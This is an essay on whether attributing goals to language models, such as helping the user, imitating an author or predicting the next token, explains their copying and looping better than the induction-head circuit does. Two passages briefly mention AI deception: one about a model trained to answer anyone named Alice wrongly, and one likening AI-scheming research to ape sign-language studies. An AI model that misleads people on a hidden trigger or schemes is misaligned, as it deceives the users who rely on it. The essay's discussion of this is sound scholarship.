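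A desire to help the user is even less useful for predicting what base models do, since nobody has trained them to help. It predicts accurate copying only when someone asks for a copy. Even then, it gives no reason to expect more mistakes when the user asks for the string in reverse.

### Continuing as the author would

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) proposes a goal that also applies to base models. People write documents to achieve their own goals, so inferring what sort of person is writing can help a model predict the text. Andreas argues that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

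Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, but the text doesn't include the author's type. Andreas trained a small language model, of an older type than the transformer, on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each. Of the articles the model generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent were consistent with a B author, and the remaining 36 percent fitted only an author who believes everything. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. Starting the model in the average state for A articles made it produce A statements 89 percent of the time.

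The model as a whole had no consistent beliefs about this toy world, but it could continue an article as a particular author would. Andreas claims only that real models sometimes approximate this.

It is much harder to say what someone who wrote fifty random tokens was trying to do. Andreas acknowledges that some training documents are written without any communicative intention and that others are produced by automated processes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the texts that contributed most to induction heads were roughly of this kind, such as XML files and database records. We could count the program that prints such records as an author and expect it to print them again, but we would be basing that prediction on the repetition in the text rather than on an author's beliefs and desires.

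The author's goal accounts for loops somewhat better. As Andreas explains, a model doesn't start out committed to a particular author, and each token it samples adds information about who might be writing. If it has happened to write the same sentence three times, the supposed author is now someone who repeats sentences, so a fourth copy fits. This helps explain why loops continue, but not why one starts in an ordinary description of a museum, whose author would have no reason to write the same sentence twice.

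Andreas opens with a sample that GPT-3 produced by greedy decoding. The narrator says twice, in identical words, that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then remembers her always making it for them. Andreas attributes errors like this contradiction to a failure to model what an author could intend. The verbatim repetition is just as odd for an author, but we would expect it from a copying mechanism that has no representation of an author.

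### Predicting the next token

Angelou (2024) writes in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* that an LLM's goal depends on the task someone gives it, but that in a broader sense its goal is to model text. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because copying a repeated random list serves the broader goal very well.

A short calculation shows how a rational predictor would arrive at copying. Suppose it has seen fifty different random tokens and thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the list will now start again. Otherwise, it expects another random draw from 50,000 tokens. The next token turns out to be the first one on the list. A restart would make this certain, while a random draw would produce it only once in 50,000 times, so

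odds of a restart = (0.001 × 1) / (0.999 × 1/50,000) ≈ 50 to 1

The predictor should now give the list's second token a probability of about 98 percent. If that token appears too, the odds rise to about 2.5 million to one.

The result changes if the tokens are common words. If the repeated word makes up 5 percent of all text, the odds of a restart are only about 1 to 50 after one match. If the next repeated words are equally common, a second match raises the odds to 2 to 5 and a third to 8 to 1. A rational predictor would therefore wait for several matches before copying common words.

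Real models also copy more reliably after several matches than after one. We would expect this if we attributed to them the goal of accurate prediction, but not if we considered only the minimal circuit.

Copying a repeated random list serves a plausible goal if we count accurate prediction as a goal. Someone who ascribed this goal to a base model could have predicted the copying without knowing about attention heads.

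### How the predictions compare

The table shows what we would expect from each goal and from the minimal circuit in six cases from the earlier sections. I reached the entries by reasoning rather than measurement, and they are not forecasts made before the results were seen. For each goal, I assume only ordinary rationality, meaning that the system does whatever would best serve the goal given the text so far.

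| What happens | Helping the user | Continuing as the author would | Predicting the next token | Induction circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base models with over 400 million parameters usually copy a short random list once several tokens have repeated | No clear prediction | Copying, if the author seems to be repeating the list | Copying | Copying |
| The training loss drops abruptly when copying appears | No prediction | No prediction | A falling loss, but no sudden drop | A drop once both heads work together, but no date |
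| Ordinary one-layer models don't learn to copy arbitrary pairs | Copying, if asked | Copying | Copying | Failure |
| Models copy strings less well backwards than forwards | No difference | No difference | No difference, once examples make the task clear | Better copying forwards |
| Models get stuck in loops | No loops | Loops may continue but shouldn't start | Loops continue, and some start | Loops continue, but no prediction of when they start |
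| Models often avoid a redundant repetition | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint | Copying, unless other components prevent it |

The circuit clearly predicts behaviour better than goals do for one-layer models and reversed strings. We couldn't infer from a model's goals that the dividing line for copying falls between one layer and two, or that blending neighbouring keys lets a single layer copy, though we might expect a smaller model to be worse at everything. Goals predict better when models refrain from copying, because the minimal circuit has no mechanism for suppressing it. Neither approach predicts when in training the loss drops.

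Loops can be consistent with the goal of accurate prediction. If a text already contains the same sentence three times, a fourth copy is likely, whether or not the model wrote the first three. The start of a loop can also be compatible with good prediction, as in Pipis and colleagues' example of a model that can't identify the useful next step. A loop looks irrational mainly if we assume the system is writing for a reader.

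Some failures are harder to reconcile with this goal. Early in training, Pythia 160M got the sentences about Mary and John wrong more often than guessing would have. On the second pass through 1,024 random tokens, an ordinary model in *Copy-Paste Language Models* did worse than uniform guessing. We could still attribute the goal if we also attributed a false belief, such as that ordinary English was about to resume. But Dennett requires a special explanation for any false belief, and nothing in the random tokens supports this one. We would be choosing the belief to fit the result, as with the lectern.

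The circuit explains the mistake about Mary and John, because copying heads promote the repeated name before a suppressing head has learned to counteract them. It explains only part of the failure on the long list.

### Does the goal add anything to the design?

According to a footnote in *Making the “stance” explicit*, one could describe a base model as wanting to minimise its prediction error, but this seems to add nothing to the design stance. Training rewarded accurate prediction, so we already know that prediction is the model's function. The essay also warns against inferring too quickly what a system wants from what its training rewards, citing Alex Turner's argument that a system trained by reward need not have reward as its goal.

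The footnote is a little hasty. For Dennett, an intentional prediction is distinctive because it assumes that the design is optimal, so we can work out what the system will do by asking what would be best. The calculation about the restarted list was a prediction of this kind, because it was based only on what a good predictor would conclude and used no information about the model's parts.

The boundary isn't sharp, however. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its purpose alone, and Dennett counts this as the design stance. But knowing that a language model's purpose is to predict text doesn't let us predict any specific output until we work out the best prediction.

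*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers another test. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those behaviours. Describing them all as attempts to get food shows what they have in common, which a physiological description would miss. By this test, we hardly need a goal to explain the copying of arbitrary tokens, because one fairly simple mechanism covers most of it.

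The test gives a different result for a model's behaviour as a whole. Token induction heads, concept heads, function vector heads and suppressing heads work differently, but all of them can improve predictions. The models with a built-in copying component reproduced random lists with only a few induction heads. Someone who knew only the circuit would miss what these models have in common with ordinary ones. Dennett makes a similar point about imaginary Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement as he orders 500 shares. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't realise that many other movements would have placed the same order.

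But we can describe the same pattern without mentioning desires, by saying that training kept whatever made predictions more accurate. The need for a unifying description is a good reason to look beyond the circuit, but not a reason to talk about wants rather than functions.

### People with the same goal

If a goal were enough to predict copying, people with the same goal should copy much as models do. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) recruited 100 people online to predict words in five passages from spoken stories, and paid a bonus for good performance. Each passage was 40 to 100 words long and appeared two to four times in a row. The words appeared one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, participants saw the last ten words again and had ten seconds to type the next one. They knew that passages would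 repeat, but not where.

The researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 small, which they had adapted to read whole words. During the first showing of one passage, the model tended to succeed on the same words as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while the model was almost perfect after a single showing. Part of the fall in correlation comes from the model's success, because its results vary little between words once it gets nearly all of them right, so the gap in accuracy is more informative.

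Vaidya and colleagues traced the gap to attention that looks like induction, which appeared sharply in the sixth of the model's 12 layers. They then made the heads in that layer favour recent words, by adding a bonus to the match score of a word k positions back:

bonus = α × k^(−e^β)

The researchers fitted a separate α and β for each head to the human answers. With α at 0.373 and β near zero, for example, the previous word's weight rises by about 45 percent before the softmax rescales the weights, while the weight of a word 64 positions back rises by less than 1 percent. This form roughly imitates how human memory fades.

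The squared difference between human and model accuracy fell by 53 percent on the answers used for fitting and by 40 percent on other answers from the same passage. The altered model also matched people more closely on passages not used for fitting. Its predictions during the first showing hardly changed. The bonus reduced several kinds of attention, not just induction, so the experiment doesn't show that induction heads alone cause the difference.

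Someone who predicted the model's behaviour by imagining a person in its place would therefore have done well on the first showing and badly on the second. One remedy is to ascribe a better memory to the model. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests, though he admits that this credits people with too much, because they forget things. The rule is almost exactly right for GPT-2 on a short passage, so the idealised version of the intentional stance suits the model better than it suits people. But an observer needs to know something about transformers to see when to leave forgetfulness out and when to include it, as with the list of 1,024 random tokens.

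The difference extends beyond GPT-2. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that mainstream models' predictions are moving further from people's, and that one of the two main reasons is the models' near-perfect memory for earlier words.

This weakens one of Angelou's arguments. Angelou considers the intentional stance the best available tool for explaining LLMs, partly because their outputs are in practice indistinguishable from a person's. That may be true of a conversation with GPT-4, the model Angelou had in mind, but not of word predictions in a repeated passage. One reader objected in a comment that the stance fails where the models' understanding has "shocking gaps". Another pointed out that we use different versions of the stance for people and for thermostats, and would have to learn a new version for language models. The experiment by Vaidya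 and colleagues suggests what that version would have to include.

### Slips and reflexes

Those who attribute beliefs and desires to language models can reply that such attributions were never meant to explain all behavior. Lederman and Mahowald note that a person's desires don't explain shivering and give the wrong predictions about slips of the tongue, yet people still have desires. On this view, a model's pointless copying is something like a reflex.

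Smith and colleagues describe how to tell a reflex from a strategy by changing the situation. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, without considering what the predator will think. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to the name and not trying to mislead her.

One way to test whether beliefs and desires predict copying is to keep the repeated words the same while changing whether repetition makes sense. The experiment by Boguraev and colleagues, with "France or Germany or Italy or", comes close to this. Most of the models repeated "France" more often when it made sense, which doesn't look like a simple reflex. But they were also sensitive to the order of the countries in the introduction, which made no significant difference to people. The copying seems to be a reflex that other parts of the model can partly control.

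Comparing copying to a reflex is a good defence of the view that models have beliefs and desires, but it doesn't help predict the copying. We need something like the induction-head circuit to predict a pointless repetition, just as we need physiology to predict shivering. Copying is also much more common than slips of the tongue, although most of it is useful.

Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that research into models' internals will produce explanations as easy to use as ones based on beliefs and desires. They compare such research to neuroscience or even atomic physics. Induction heads are an exception, since the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] is at least as easy to apply as any of the three goals. Lederman and Mahowald accept that people can have a good intuition for why an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it, produced a particular word. An induction head does something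 similar with statistics from the current text.

They prefer to explain ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, as a lookup table because this also predicts its mistakes. The same reasoning supports using the circuit to explain a model's copying, since the circuit also predicts the model's mistakes.

### Does the goal belong to a character?

Another reply is that the goals belong to a character that the model plays, not to the network. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare a model to an accomplished actor. Playing a gangster doesn't make an actor want to hurt people, and we can't tell from the role how the actor will behave offstage. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related idea, that each session with a model creates a separate agent. One agent might want to beat you at chess and have no interest in poetry, while another wants only to write a poem.

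The view that a model plays characters explains why its apparent goals can change so much from one prompt to the next, but it doesn't explain the copying. A repeated random list gives the model no character to play, and nothing about a helpful assistant explains why a chat model gets stuck in a loop. In these cases we would look for the cause in the mechanism that produces the text rather than in the character.

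Summerfield and colleagues are wary of mental language where a simpler explanation would do. They compare research on scheming by AI systems with the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Nim once produced a string of 16 signs, mostly repeating those for "give", "orange", "eat", "me" and "you". Herb Terrace, who ran the project, asked whether the apes were forming sentences or had just learned that a flurry of signs brought food sooner. His analysis also showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

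Studies of copying should use controls that rule out the simpler explanation. One such control is random tokens, which remove any meaning that might give a model a reason to repeat itself. The simpler explanation of Nim's signing still assumed that he wanted the orange, whereas the induction circuit explains copying without any desire.

### Exact words and broad patterns

Another reply is that attributions of belief and desire are idealisations. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and then lowers the estimate as the evidence requires. He also admits that the method may predict very well that a politician will side with the unions, but can't predict the exact words of the politician's speech. Copying is entirely a matter of exact words, so the table compares the methods on the kind of prediction where the intentional stance is weakest by Dennett's own account.

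Attributing beliefs and desires would work better for predicting answers to other questions. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking for facts about Lu. The model might answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. These answers are easy to predict if we ascribe to the model the belief that Lu is a professor. We couldn't predict them from the induction circuit, because the answers don't appear in the prompt.

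Idealisation has limits, though. Dennett points out that ascribing beliefs to a system gives us no predictive power if we can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid given those beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein regard unstable outputs as potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They think coding agents, which plan and carry out long tasks, behave in ways that suggest real goals. But they note that users set those goals and that the agents they describe start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and they leave the question open.

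In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside a model can settle whether it has beliefs. Researchers often search for beliefs by training a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Friedman and Duede object that this can't distinguish believing a statement from accepting it for some practical purpose. Acceptance, unlike belief, changes with the practical stakes, so telling the two apart requires observing behaviour in many situations. Friedman and Duede want to combine such observations with tools for studying a model's internals.

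Researchers already do this to some extent when they identify induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens and then switch them off. A fair comparison of the two methods would also have people write down their predictions before seeing the results. One group would know the model's training objective and the task, and the other the circuit. Strings with many internal repeats, such as "a b a c a b a d", would be useful tests. Under all three goals, a model should copy such a string accurately when the task is clear, but a head that matches only the latest token would have four places to copy from after every "a".
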